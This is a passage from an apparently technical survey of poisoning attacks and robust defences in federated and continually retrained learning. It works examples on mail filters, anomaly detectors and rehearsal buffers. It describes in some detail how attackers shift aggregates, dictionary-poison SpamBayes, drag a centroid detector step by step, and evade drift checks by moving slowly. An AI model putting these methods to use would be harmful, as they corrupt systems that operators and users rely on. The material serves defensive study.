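The shift is hidden by the noise in any one round but exceeds it after about 11 rounds. The calculation assumes that nothing pulls the parameter back, whereas honest gradients do pull back the mail filter's threshold, so it fits best where honest data barely constrain a parameter. The danger is greater in a system that retrains for months.

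A rule that looks only at the current round can't prevent this. Suppose again that ten participants train the weight of the rare word "escrow", but now each trains on random batches of messages. In one system, everyone is honest, and in each round a different participant happens to draw messages containing the word. That participant sends a gradient of 10 and the other nine send 0, so the honest average is 1. In another system, one Byzantine participant sends 10 in every round, and the honest average is 0.

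Each round looks the same in both systems, with nine zeros and a ten. A rule without memory has to return the same number in both, so in at least one it is wrong by 0.5 or more, in the same direction every round. The median returns 0, which is right only in the second system.

A server that also uses earlier rounds can tell the two systems apart. Over 100 rounds, each participant in the honest system averages 1, while in the other system nine participants average 0 and one averages 10.

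### Momentum as a defence

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) uses this idea against attacks that persist over many rounds. Each honest participant keeps a running average of its own gradients, called momentum, and sends that instead of its latest gradient g:

m(new) = 0.9 × m(old) + 0.1 × g.

If the noise in g is independent from round to round with variance σ², the variance of m settles at

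σ² × 0.1² / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.053σ².

Its standard deviation is the square root of that, about 23% of the original, so an attacker that has to stay within the honest spread can deviate less than a quarter as far. In the honest "escrow" system, the gradients have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, which momentum reduces to about 0.7. A participant that sends 10 every time now stands out, and the median is near 1 instead of 0.

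Participants have to apply momentum to their own updates before the server combines them. If the server instead averages its combined updates over time, those updates already contain the false part, and averaging leaves a constant bias unchanged. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) repeats earlier researchers' conclusion that momentum on the server doesn't give the same protection.

The 2020 paper combines momentum with centred clipping. Instead of capping an update's length, this caps its distance from a reference point v, which is usually the previous round's combined momentum:

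v(new) = v + average of (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖),

where xᵢ is participant i's update and τ is the cap. If v is already close to the honest average, one such step is enough for a robust result. It takes about as much computation as the median. The server only needs a sum of capped differences, so the method can also work with secure aggregation.

### What momentum leaves open

Momentum makes the attackers' shift accumulate more slowly but doesn't stop it. If attackers scale their shift down to match the narrower spread of honest updates, it falls from 0.1 to 0.023. The accumulated shift then overtakes the noise after about 210 rounds instead of 11, and many training runs last longer than that.

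With centred clipping, the server sends its combined momentum to everyone, so attackers know where the clipping is centred. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* presents an attack that uses this information to get past the clipping. It also presents redesigned versions of the small coordinated shifts and reversed updates that centred clipping had withstood.

Participants must also take part often enough to build a useful history. If a server draws 100 of 10,000 phones in each round, each phone takes part about once in 100 rounds, and any running average it kept would describe a model that has since changed. The "escrow" argument further assumes that the same participants stay Byzantine, but Xie, Koyejo and Gupta allow attackers to control different participants in different rounds. If a different participant sent the false 10 each time, the server could not tell the two systems apart,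 however much history it kept.

Finally, averaging over time removes only differences that come from chance. In the threshold example, the honest participants disagree because their mail differs, and they do so in the same way in every round. Momentum therefore changes none of the results for attackers who favour 5.4, and centred clipping with a cap of 0.2 settles at 5.2, the same as the median.

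## When honest participants disagree

Differences between honest participants' data set a limit that no aggregation rule can pass, and ten participants are enough to prove it.

Suppose the ten participants each report which threshold works best on their own mail. Eight report 5 and two report 9. The operator knows that two of the ten are Byzantine, but not which two.

- If the two who report 9 are lying, all eight honest participants favour 5, so the correct threshold is 5.
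- If two of those who report 5 are lying, the honest participants are six who favour 5 and two who favour 9. The correct threshold is their mean, (6 × 5 + 2 × 9) / 8 = 6.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so a rule that uses only those numbers returns the same answer. The correct answer is 6 if the liars reported 5, and 5 if they reported 9. The best compromise, 5.5, is off by 0.5 in both cases. If each 0.1-wide band of scores holds 2% of messages, that error makes 10% of decisions wrong.

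The same example gives the lower bound of f/(n − 2f) on the robustness coefficient, which compares a rule's squared error with the variance of the honest updates. If the liars reported 9, the honest variance is zero, so a rule with a finite coefficient must return 5. But if the liars reported 5, that answer has a squared error of 1, and the honest variance is (6 × 1² + 2 × 3²) / 8 = 3. The coefficient is then at least 1/3, which equals 2/(10 − 4). Allouah, Gupta and colleagues prove the general bound in the same way, using n − f reports of 0 and f reports of 1. For ten participants, the bound rises from 1/8 when f = 1 to 2 when f = 4.

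### From one round to a whole training run

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that for any training method, there are participants for whom the squared size of the final honest gradient is at least of order (f/n) × G², where G² is the largest variance between honest gradients. Running the method longer or computing more gradients does not remove this lower bound.

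The proof assumes that such a largest variance exists, and in some very simple tasks it does not. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two honest participants and one parameter θ, where one participant's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. The variance between them is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does. They therefore let the variance rise with the size of the honest gradient:

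variance ≤ G² + B² × (size of the honest gradient)².

Under this condition, they proved that no method can guarantee anything unless f/n < 1/(2 + B²). Below that share, the unavoidable excess loss is at least

(1/8μ) × G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ is the smallest curvature of the honest loss. In the threshold example, μ = 1, G² = 3 and B = 0, so the formula gives 0.125. That is exactly the excess loss at the compromise of 5.5, which is ½ × 0.5².

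B is above zero when some participants' data affect a parameter much more than others' do. Suppose that the six participants who favour 5 in both cases get hardly any mail with scores near the threshold, so their gradients are a tenth as strong. If the liars are the other two who reported 5, the correct threshold is now (2 × 9 + 0.6 × 5) / 2.6 = 8.1 instead of 6. If the liars reported 9, it is still 5. The two possible answers are now 3.1 apart instead of 1 because the six honest participants have much less weight in the average.

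An honest majority is therefore necessary but may not be enough. In one experiment, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues trained a simple model on handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit. They added between one and nine Byzantine participants, who sent reversed gradients. All four robust rules they tested failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine. Their formula would give that limit if B² were 2.

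Karimireddy and colleagues found one way around the floor. If a model has enough parameters to fit every honest participant's data at once, all the honest gradients shrink to zero at the same point and false updates stand out. For example, if some people favour a threshold of 5 and others favour 9 because their mail is in another language, a single threshold cannot suit both groups, but a filter with a threshold for each language could. The guarantee also requires B² < 1/(60cδ), where δ is the Byzantine share and c is a constant that depends on the rule. With c = 1 and 10% of participants Byzantine, B² must be below 0.17, a strict condition. This approach also doesn't help when honest participants label the same message differently, since no single filter can agree with all of them.

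### Honest minorities lose out without any attack

If all ten participants in the example are honest, the median is still 5, and the two who favour 9 don't affect it, just as they didn't affect the trimmed mean with f = 2 earlier. Their updates look just like an attack, so a rule that protects against two liars can't let them affect the result.

To measure this effect, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with 20 participants, all honest. Each digit had a fraction as many images as the one before it, so some digits were rare. They either spread the images evenly among the participants or sorted them so that each participant held different digits. The table also shows a test with 25 participants, five of them Byzantine, which used sorted data and equally common digits.

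| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, different data | Five Byzantine, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |

An accuracy of 80% to 90% corresponds to a model that has learned only the two or three most common digits. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this failure because those digits also make up most of the test images. Larger batches don't fix it, because a participant that has only images of 7s computes the gradient for 7s however many images it uses.

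The Byzantine participants in the last column used the mimic attack, in which they all copy the update of one honest participant. No test of individual updates can identify them, since their updates are identical to a real one. The attack gives one participant's data too much weight, which hardly affects the plain average but can distort the result of a rule that searches for the most typical update. The attackers who favoured 5.4 in the earlier threshold test had the same effect, because they matched the honest participant at the edge of the range.

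### Mixing updates before combining them

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which makes the updates more alike before a robust rule combines them. In each round, the server:

1. shuffles the updates at random
2. divides them into buckets of s updates each, usually two
3. averages each bucket
4. applies the robust rule to the bucket averages.

Suppose six honest participants favour 5 and four favour 9. The true mean is 6.6, but the median is 5. If the participants are shuffled into buckets of two, the bucket averages can be 5, 7 or 9, and their median is 7 in 95% of shuffles. The error therefore usually falls from 1.6 to 0.4.

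In the test without attackers, buckets of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% and the geometric median's from 82.6% to 97.3%. Under the mimic attack, the geometric median's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 91.2%, but Krum still reached only 53.2%.

The drawback is that one Byzantine participant corrupts a whole bucket, as also happens when a server sums updates in small groups to hide individual ones. In the worst case, buckets of two lower the tolerable Byzantine share from a half to a quarter.

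In nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah, Gupta and colleagues introduced, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. This does not depend on a random shuffle. With f = 2 in the same example, the eight reports closest to a 5 are six 5s and two 9s, which average 6. The eight closest to a 9 are four 9s and four 5s, which average 7. The mixed reports are therefore six 6s and four 7s, and their median is 6 instead of 5.

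When two participants favour 9 and the other eight favour 5, the median is still 5 after mixing, and after bucketing with any shuffle. With f = 2, no method could safely move the result towards 9, because those two participants could be Byzantine. Mixing and bucketing help honest minorities larger than f.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues also tried both methods in their test with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine. The table lists the results beside the worst-case accuracies given earlier for the rules alone.

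| Rule | On its own | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing helped every rule, while bucketing made the geometric median worse. The figures somewhat overstate performance because they record the best accuracy at any point in each run. Even by this measure, the best combination with mixing was 19 points less accurate than training without an attack.

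The proof for mixing doesn't explain these results. It bounds the new robustness coefficient by 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1), where κ is the old one. However large κ is, this bound is lower than κ only if fewer than about a ninth of participants are Byzantine, and here 24% were. Mixing also computes the distance between every pair of updates, so, like Krum, it takes a lot of computation when there are many participants.

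### Ignoring distant updates

Centred clipping did very well in tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, who strongly recommended it for practical use. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that it can fail badly against very large false updates. Clipping reduces the pull of a distant update but does not remove it. If nine honest participants have a mean of 5.0 and four attackers favour 100, clipping at a distance of 1 settles at v = 5.44, the solution to 9 × (5 − v) + 4 = 0.

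Their alternative ignores such updates altogether. The server starts from an estimate v and repeats the step

v(new) = v + (1/n) × sum of (xᵢ − v) over all updates within a distance τ of v.

With τ = 1 and v starting at the median of 5.2, the four attackers have no influence and v settles at 5.0. The procedure is called "truncated-quadratic" because the loss it minimises grows with the square of the distance up to τ and is constant beyond it. The server estimates τ from the median of the updates, their typical distance from that median, and an assumed f. Setting f to just under half of the participants worked about as well as knowing its true value.

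Wang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 20 participants, seven of them Byzantine, after sorting half of the training data by digit. Across six attacks, the new rule's lowest accuracy was 91.5%. The median's lowest was 57.8%, and the geometric median and the Huber rule, which they proved equivalent to centred clipping, both fell below 10%. On CIFAR-10, with four of 25 participants Byzantine, the new rule's lowest accuracy was 68.2% and the next best was 53.3%.

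The new rule's advantage appears mainly against attacks that send large updates. Against the small coordinated shifts from *A Little Is Enough*, it scored 91.5% on digits with seven attackers, while the Huber rule scored 94.3%. The paper proves the same bound on the robustness coefficient for both rules, so the evidence that the new one is better comes from examples and experiments. The paper also tests only existing attacks, and an attacker who knows the rule could stay just inside τ.

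The cutoff does not help small honest minorities either. With τ = 1, the two participants who favour 9 lie outside it, and the filter settles at 5.

### Learning how much weight each participant gets

Instead of a fixed rule for all participants, the server can learn a weight for each one during training. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, developed such a method, FedLAW, for small groups of long-term participants such as hospitals or banks. Each round works as follows:

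1. The server sends out the model, and participants return their gradients.
2. The server uses the current weights to compute a trial model and sends it out.
3. Participants return their loss and their gradient on the trial model.
4. The server raises the weight of participants whose original gradient points the same way as the weighted sum of the new ones, and lowers it for those who report a high loss.
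5. It keeps only the s largest weights, sets the rest to zero, and adjusts the remaining ones so that none exceeds a cap and they add up to 1.
6. It updates the original model with the new weights.

The experiments used 200 participants, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, with data that differed moderately between participants and 40% of them training on flipped labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy. The best alternative, Bulyan, reached 62.2%, despite having no guarantee at that share of malicious participants. With reversed gradients and more unequal data, FedLAW led the best alternative by 3 points. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds.

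Each round takes two exchanges of messages instead of one, though Parsa and colleagues found that faster learning can make up for this. Byzantine participants can also lie about their losses, which a separate theorem covers.

FedLAW is meant to give honest participants with unusual data a fairer share than equal weights would, but its objective can also work against them. It chooses the weights and model that together minimize the weighted loss. In the example with eight reports of 5 and two of 9, suppose the server keeps eight participants and caps each weight at 1/8. Keeping the eight who favour 5 gives a loss of zero, so the minority gets no weight. An honest hospital with unusually difficult cases might receive less weight for the same reason.

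### Outside information and several models

The proof at the start of this section relies on the server having only the ten reports and having to choose one threshold. Relaxing either condition can break the tie.

Trusted data provide outside information. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, use them to compute a reference direction, then bend each update towards it instead of discarding the ones that disagree. In the version of the method without attackers, an update g becomes

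(1 − λ) × g + λ × (‖g‖/‖r‖) × r,

where r is the reference and λ is larger the more g's direction differs from r's. The version for Byzantine settings takes r from the trusted data. An honest participant with unusual data therefore keeps part of its own direction. But the trusted data have to include cases like the minority's, or the reference will pull the model away from them.

The server can also keep several candidate models. In the example, it could offer filters with thresholds of 5 and 9 and let each participant keep whichever works better on its own mail. The server then doesn't need to identify the liars. If they reported 9, no honest participant chooses that filter, and if they reported 5, the two honest participants who favour 9 still get the filter they need. Karimireddy and colleagues mention two earlier methods that cluster participants to cope with differences in their data.

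Each candidate model still needs an honest majority in its own group, so a group needs more than f honest members to be safe. If the two Byzantine participants reported 13 and the server grouped them with the two honest participants who favour 9, half of that group would be Byzantine. Each model also learns from less data, and participants need some labelled examples to choose between the models. The approach doesn't work where everyone must share one decision, such as a single alarm for a whole plant.

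### When the plain average does better

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* gives conditions under which an operator is better off without a robust rule. The proof that favours the plain average assumes:

- Byzantine participants falsify only labels. They keep the real inputs and follow the training procedure exactly.
- Their gradients stay within some distance A of the honest average.
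- Honest participants' data differ so much that their own gradients lie about as far from the average. The paper calls the largest such distance ξ.

Under these conditions, the squared gradient remaining after training is of order δ²A² for the plain average, where δ is the share of participants that are Byzantine. No method that treats participants alike can do better than order δ² × min(A², ξ²), so the average is as good as possible when A and ξ are similar. The trimmed mean's bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is about 1.6 when 10% of participants are Byzantine and 25 when 40% are.

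The paper shows why A and ξ can be similar for a simple classifier when each honest participant holds a single class. A false label can change the gradient only by an amount that depends on the size of the inputs, and the gradients of honest participants with different classes already differ by about that much. For example, the gradient of a participant who labels pictures of 7s as 2s stands out no more than that of an honest participant who has only pictures of 2s.

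Suppose the mail filter's threshold can only run from 0 to 10, and six honest participants favour 3 while three favour 9. The honest mean is 5. A tenth participant with false labels can only move the plain average to between 4.5 and 5.5. The median is 3 whatever the tenth participant does, which is 2 below the honest mean. The trimmed mean does about as well as the plain average here, as the theory suggests for a small Byzantine share.

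The experiments used ten participants, one of whom had false labels, and split the data in three ways. When everyone had similar data, the average was noticeably worse than the robust rules for a simple model on handwritten digits. When the data differed moderately, the best methods for that model were FABA, which repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average, and LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels. The average was the best in every test only when each participant held a single class. In that case, the trimmed mean failed completely on neural networks.

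Even the average fell well short of training without an attack. Part of that loss was unavoidable, because the poisoned participant held the only images of its class.

This does not contradict the finding by Farhadkhani and colleagues that poisoned data are as hard to defend against as false updates. They proved this for a poisoner who can cause unlimited disturbance, whereas one who changes only the labels can move the gradient only so far. The mimic results also fit the theory, because the false updates in that attack were copies of honest ones and averaging did better than all the robust rules.

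More recent tests show that some robust rules stay accurate despite false labels, even when participants' data differ. Wang and colleagues sorted 70% of the training data by digit and flipped the labels of six of 20 participants. The truncated-quadratic rule reached 96.5% accuracy and the geometric median 96.1%, while the trimmed mean reached 88.1%. They did not test the plain average, so the results don't show whether these rules do better than it.

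The paper's example of a suitable setting is a secure email system in a government or university, where a hostile user can mark spam as legitimate but cannot easily change the software. Users of a public app may be able to change its software, and one false update can corrupt the plain average. Capping the length of each update restores some of the protection.

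## Models retrained continually on incoming data

SpamBayes is a mail filter that learns from examples of spam and legitimate mail. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They imagined an organisation that shares one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it periodically, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. Attackers who supplied 1% of the training messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

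The organisation can't avoid the danger by refusing to retrain, because a filter that never changes gets steadily worse as spammers change their wording and new customers and projects bring new words into legitimate mail. Old mail may stay in the training set, and many systems start the new parameters from the old ones, so an error that gets in once can carry over into later versions. The operator then compares the next filter with one that is already wrong.

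### Ruining a filter with correctly labelled spam

The attackers in this study controlled only the body of their messages, not the headers. The filter always learned from these messages as spam, so every label was correct.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Apart from a correction for words it has rarely seen, the score is

score = s / (s + h),

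where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a score for the whole message. By default it labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "tender" appears in 50 of the legitimate ones and none of the spam. The word's spam score is 0. If an attacker sends 101 messages containing it, the word then appears in 2% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.66. If the same messages also contain a very common word such as "meeting", found in 1,000 legitimate messages, that word's score rises only to 0.09. The attack does most damage to moderately rare words, including the names and technical terms that would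 otherwise mark a message as genuine.

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can put a whole dictionary in every message. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet newsgroups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings, and it produced the 36% figure. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail. An operator who counted words would notice this, though one who only counted messages might not.

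A focused attack is harder to detect. The attacker guesses the words of one message the victim hasn't received yet, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing the competitor's name, products and staff. The researchers tested this on 20 target messages and an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the spam scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly. Testing each message's effect on the filter before training on it stops the dictionary attack but misses this one, because the message it harms hasn't arrived yet.

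The researchers also tried recalculating the filter's thresholds at each retraining, reasoning that an attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. The filter stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attackers supplied only 1% of the messages. Users would have had to sort that mail themselves.

### How far an attacker can drag a detector

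Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can move a model over thousands of small retrainings, whereas the spam study measured the damage from one. They studied a simple detector that stores past readings, takes their average as the centre of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm for any reading more than a distance r from that centre. It keeps learning from readings that raise no alarm.

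The attacker wants the detector to accept a target reading that now lies well outside the boundary. Sending that reading immediately would trigger an alarm, so the best strategy is to send readings exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the target. Each one pulls the centre slightly towards the target, and the boundary moves with the centre, so the next false reading can lie slightly further out. No single reading looks abnormal, because the detector compares each one with a baseline that the earlier ones have moved.

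Suppose the detector begins with n readings and never discards any. The first false reading moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on, because each new reading counts for less in a larger store. After i false readings, the shift D, measured in radii, is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Nelson and Joseph first proved this logarithmic bound in 2006. It implies that the attacker needs at least n × (eᴰ − 1) false readings, a number that grows exponentially with the distance D.

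A detector that never forgets also adapts slowly to honest change, so many systems keep a fixed number of readings. In the simplest version, each new reading takes the place of one n-th of the current average. Every false reading then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, and

D = i/n.

The table gives the number of false readings needed for a detector with n = 1,000, if the attacker sends all the new data.

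| Shift in radii | All readings kept | Fixed window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,400 | 5,000 |

Changing which old reading the detector drops does not help much. Dropping one at random gives the same shift on average, and Kloft and Laskov reached the same pessimistic conclusion about dropping the oldest. They also tried dropping the stored reading closest to the new one, which keeps the stored readings varied. In simulations the shift still grew linearly, and for high-dimensional data it grew faster than under the simplest version.

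They then used 20 known exploits to attack a detector of this last kind, trained on 250 real web requests. The attacks succeeded after the attacker had overwritten between 0% and 35% of the stored requests.

### How honest data hold the centre back

An attacker rarely controls all the incoming data. Suppose each new reading comes from the attacker with probability v and otherwise from an honest source whose readings average out at the original centre. A false reading pushes the centre outwards by 1/n of a radius. An honest one pulls it back by D/n on average, because it comes from a place D radii away. The expected change per reading is therefore

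(v − (1 − v) × D) / n.

The pull grows as the centre moves, until the two forces balance at

D = v / (1 − v).

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can shift the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, and one who supplies 10% can shift it by about 0.11, however long the attack lasts. An attacker would have to supply 75% of the data to move it by three radii.

The window length n does not affect this ceiling, only how quickly the attack approaches it. With v = 10%, the centre covers 90% of the distance to the ceiling after about 2,600 readings if the window holds 1,000, and after about 256,000 if it holds 100,000. A long window therefore gives the operator more time to notice an attack, but it makes the detector slower to follow honest changes. If a plant's normal signals shift, a detector that has 9,000 old readings and keeps everything will have moved only a tenth of the way after 1,000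 new ones, while one that keeps just the latest 1,000 will have caught up completely.

The ceiling assumes that the detector accepts every honest reading. But once the centre has moved, the detector rejects honest readings that fall outside the boundary on the far side, which weakens their pull on the centre. To contain this effect, Kloft and Laskov had the operator stop learning and restore a safe version if the false alarm rate passes a limit. With v = 10% and a limit of 0.5%, the ceiling rises only from 0.111 to 0.117.

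These figures held up on real web traffic. For each of the 20 exploits, the researchers measured how far it lay outside the boundary and calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to get it accepted. The shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. When they simulated an exploit with a predicted share of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

Limiting how much of the training data any one source can supply therefore lowers the ceiling itself, which a long window can't do. The limit should apply to shares as well as counts, because an amount of traffic that is negligible on a busy site can easily poison a quiet one. To make up 15.2% of the traffic, an attacker needs about 180 requests a day on a site with 1,000 honest daily requests, and about 180,000 on a site with a million. Like the caps on participants' datasets, the limit works only if the operator can tell sources apart.

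### When no defence can guarantee recovery

The centroid results concern one simple detector and one form of attack. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked which attacks a continually trained model can survive. In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, and usually can't go back to earlier ones. They studied methods that penalize moving away from the previous parameters, so that the model doesn't forget what it learned.

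Attacks can be classified by three properties. An attack is frequent if it poisons a fixed share of all tasks, and infrequent if it poisons only a fixed number of tasks however long the system runs. It is unbounded if the size of each corruption can grow with the number of tasks. It is shifted if the corruptions push in some direction on average, instead of being random errors that average to zero.

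| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Model can still converge to the right answer |
| Frequent | Bounded | Random errors only | Model can still converge to the right answer |

The proof for frequent, shifted attacks needs only one parameter. Take a mail filter whose correct threshold is 5.0, and suppose each retraining sets

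new threshold = c × old threshold + (1 − c) × threshold favoured by the new mail,

where c, between 0 and 1, expresses how cautious the operator is. The operator may choose a different c each time. Suppose the filter begins at 8.0, and attackers corrupt every batch of mail so that it favours 5.4. With c = 0.5, the threshold moves to 6.7, 6.05, 5.73 and eventually 5.4. In general, after T retrainings the expected error is

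0.4 + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T) × (3.0 − 0.4).

If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the filter's initial error of 3.0 disappears, but the filter ends up 0.4 too high. Otherwise, the attackers have less influence, but part of the initial error remains, as it would even without an attack. No choice of c solves both problems, because letting honest mail correct the filter lets false mail influence it equally.

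Random errors are easier to handle because averaging over T retrainings can divide their variance by as much as T. They prevent convergence only if the attacker can make them larger as the system runs longer. With 100 retrainings and a corruption variance of 100 in each, the squared error of the final threshold will be at least about 1.

In both proofs the attacker poisons every task, which is far more than most attackers could manage. The results also cover only methods that work through the penalty, so they don't apply to an operator who checks each version against trusted data.

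### Telling an attack from a correction

An operator might try to block attacks by rejecting any retraining that moves the model too far. Hu and Duan point out that this rule would also reject good batches that make large corrections to a bad model.

Suppose the filter is at the correct threshold of 5.0 with c = 0.5, and the operator rejects any step larger than 0.5. Attackers corrupt ten batches in a row, each raising the threshold by 0.2, and then stop. The threshold is now 7.0, and no step was large enough to be rejected. The best threshold for the next honest batch is 5.0, so retraining on it would lower the threshold to 6.0. The operator rejects this step of 1.0 and every honest batch after it, so the threshold stays at 7.0.

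Hu and Duan's solution, task-to-task verification, uses the last two steps together. The operator knows how cautious each retraining was, so it can combine the two steps to cancel out the model's earlier state. For a single threshold, the resulting score is proportional to the difference between the thresholds that best fit the last two batches, and it doesn't depend on the filter's earlier threshold.

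The full procedure works as follows:

1. The system keeps its recent models and computes the score after each retraining.
2. It compares the score with the average of recent scores, and raises an alarm if the new one is several times larger.
3. After an alarm it discards both of the last two retrainings, because the score doesn't reveal which of the two was bad, and goes back to the model before them.

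In the example, the last false batch favoured 7.2 and the first honest one favours 5.0, so the check raises an alarm and returns the threshold to 6.8. The following honest batches are consistent with each other, so they raise no alarm, and the threshold falls to 5.9 and then 5.45. This time the check delays the correction by one retraining instead of blocking it permanently.

An attacker who moves slowly can get past the check. In the same example, each false batch during the attack favoured a threshold only 0.2 higher than the one before, which could easily pass for ordinary variation in people's mail. Hu and Duan's guarantee allows for such undetected attacks because the rest of the data dilutes them. They proved that, with a suitable alarm threshold, the error added by K poisoned tasks out of T shrinks in proportion to K²/T. Ten poisoned tasks may thus need a hundred times as many retrainings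 as one for the added error to fall to the same level.

That dilution relies on a penalty that grows with all the data the model has ever seen, so the model adapts slowly, like a detector that never discards a reading. The proof also assumes that the correct answer never changes, and it covers linear models with corrupted labels. A mail filter retrained every week does not exactly meet either condition.

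In experiments that went beyond the theory, Hu and Duan split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks in each. They trained a whole network on CIFAR-10 but retrained only the last layer of an existing model on CIFAR-100. The check caught all ten attacks in both cases. With the check, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Without it, accuracy improved more slowly but did not drop suddenly when a poisoned task arrived, so an operator watching only accuracy would probably have seen nothing wrong.

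When attackers poison nearly every task with random errors, the check is useless because it would discard everything. The researchers instead strengthen the penalty on the parameters where errors in the data would do most harm. This reduced the error left by the attack in a special case they could analyse fully, and it sped up learning under attack in their CIFAR-100 experiment.

### Attacks on the store of old examples

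Many continually trained models avoid forgetting by rehearsal instead of a penalty. They keep a small store of old examples and mix some into every training batch. Hu and Duan compared one such method, iCaRL, with EWC, a penalty method. The rehearsal method did better under infrequent, shifted attacks, because clean old examples counteracted the poisoned new ones, but significantly worse under frequent attacks.

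A store of training examples helps only while the examples are correct and used properly. If a false example gets in, the model trains on it repeatedly. When each batch uses 50 examples from a store of 500, each stored example returns about once every ten batches. A contributor who poisons the store once can therefore influence training long after they stop contributing.

*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) showed that an attacker can seriously damage a model without adding false data. The attacker, an insider or compromised software, chooses which stored examples the model rehearses but can't change the images, the labels, the model or the batch size. An auditor also checks that the mix of classes in each batch stays close to the mix in the stored data.

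The attacker keeps a running record of the model's loss on each class. It then shifts the mix as far as the audit allows, from the classes with the lowest recorded loss to those with the highest. Even a small tolerance leaves room for a large shift. If a batch rehearses 50 examples, five from each of ten classes, and the audit allows 10% of the mix to move, the attacker can move five examples, which is enough to remove one class from the batch and double another. The audit checks only how many examples come from each class, so the attacker can also choose which examples within a class to use.

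The distance between the mixes was measured in two ways. The gentler attack keeps some of every class, while the harsher one can remove a class entirely. The table gives final accuracy for the simplest form of rehearsal.

| Dataset | No attack | Gentler attack | Harsher attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 29.3% | 25.1% |
| CORe50 (50 classes) | 55.4% | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
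| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.0% | 8.2% | 6.5% |

Sharshar and colleagues also set warning limits much tighter than the audit's allowance. With this form of rehearsal, the gentler attack stayed within those limits on all four datasets, while the harsher attack exceeded them on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Three more elaborate rehearsal methods also lost much of their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the most resistant of the three fell from 65.2% to 34.2% accuracy under the gentler attack.

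This attacker resembles a Byzantine server with much less power. It isn't a Byzantine participant in the usual sense, because it contributes no data or updates. No aggregation rule would help, since all the examples and updates are genuine. An operator who rehearses old data has to protect the program that selects the examples as carefully as the data itself, and should log each example it picks. The attack does not apply to systems that don't store old data.

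### Mistakes that cost something every round

Some models make real decisions while they learn, such as which advertisement to show next. For these it isn't enough that the model ends up in a good place, because every wrong decision on the way has already had its effect. Researchers measure the total cost by regret, which is the loss the model actually incurred over T rounds minus the loss of the best fixed parameters, chosen with hindsight:

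regret = L₁(w₁) + … + L_T(w_T) − min over w of [L₁(w) + … + L_T(w)].

Here w_t is the model in round t and L_t is the honest participants' average loss in that round. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Without Byzantine participants, standard methods achieve regret of order √T, or log T for suitably curved losses.

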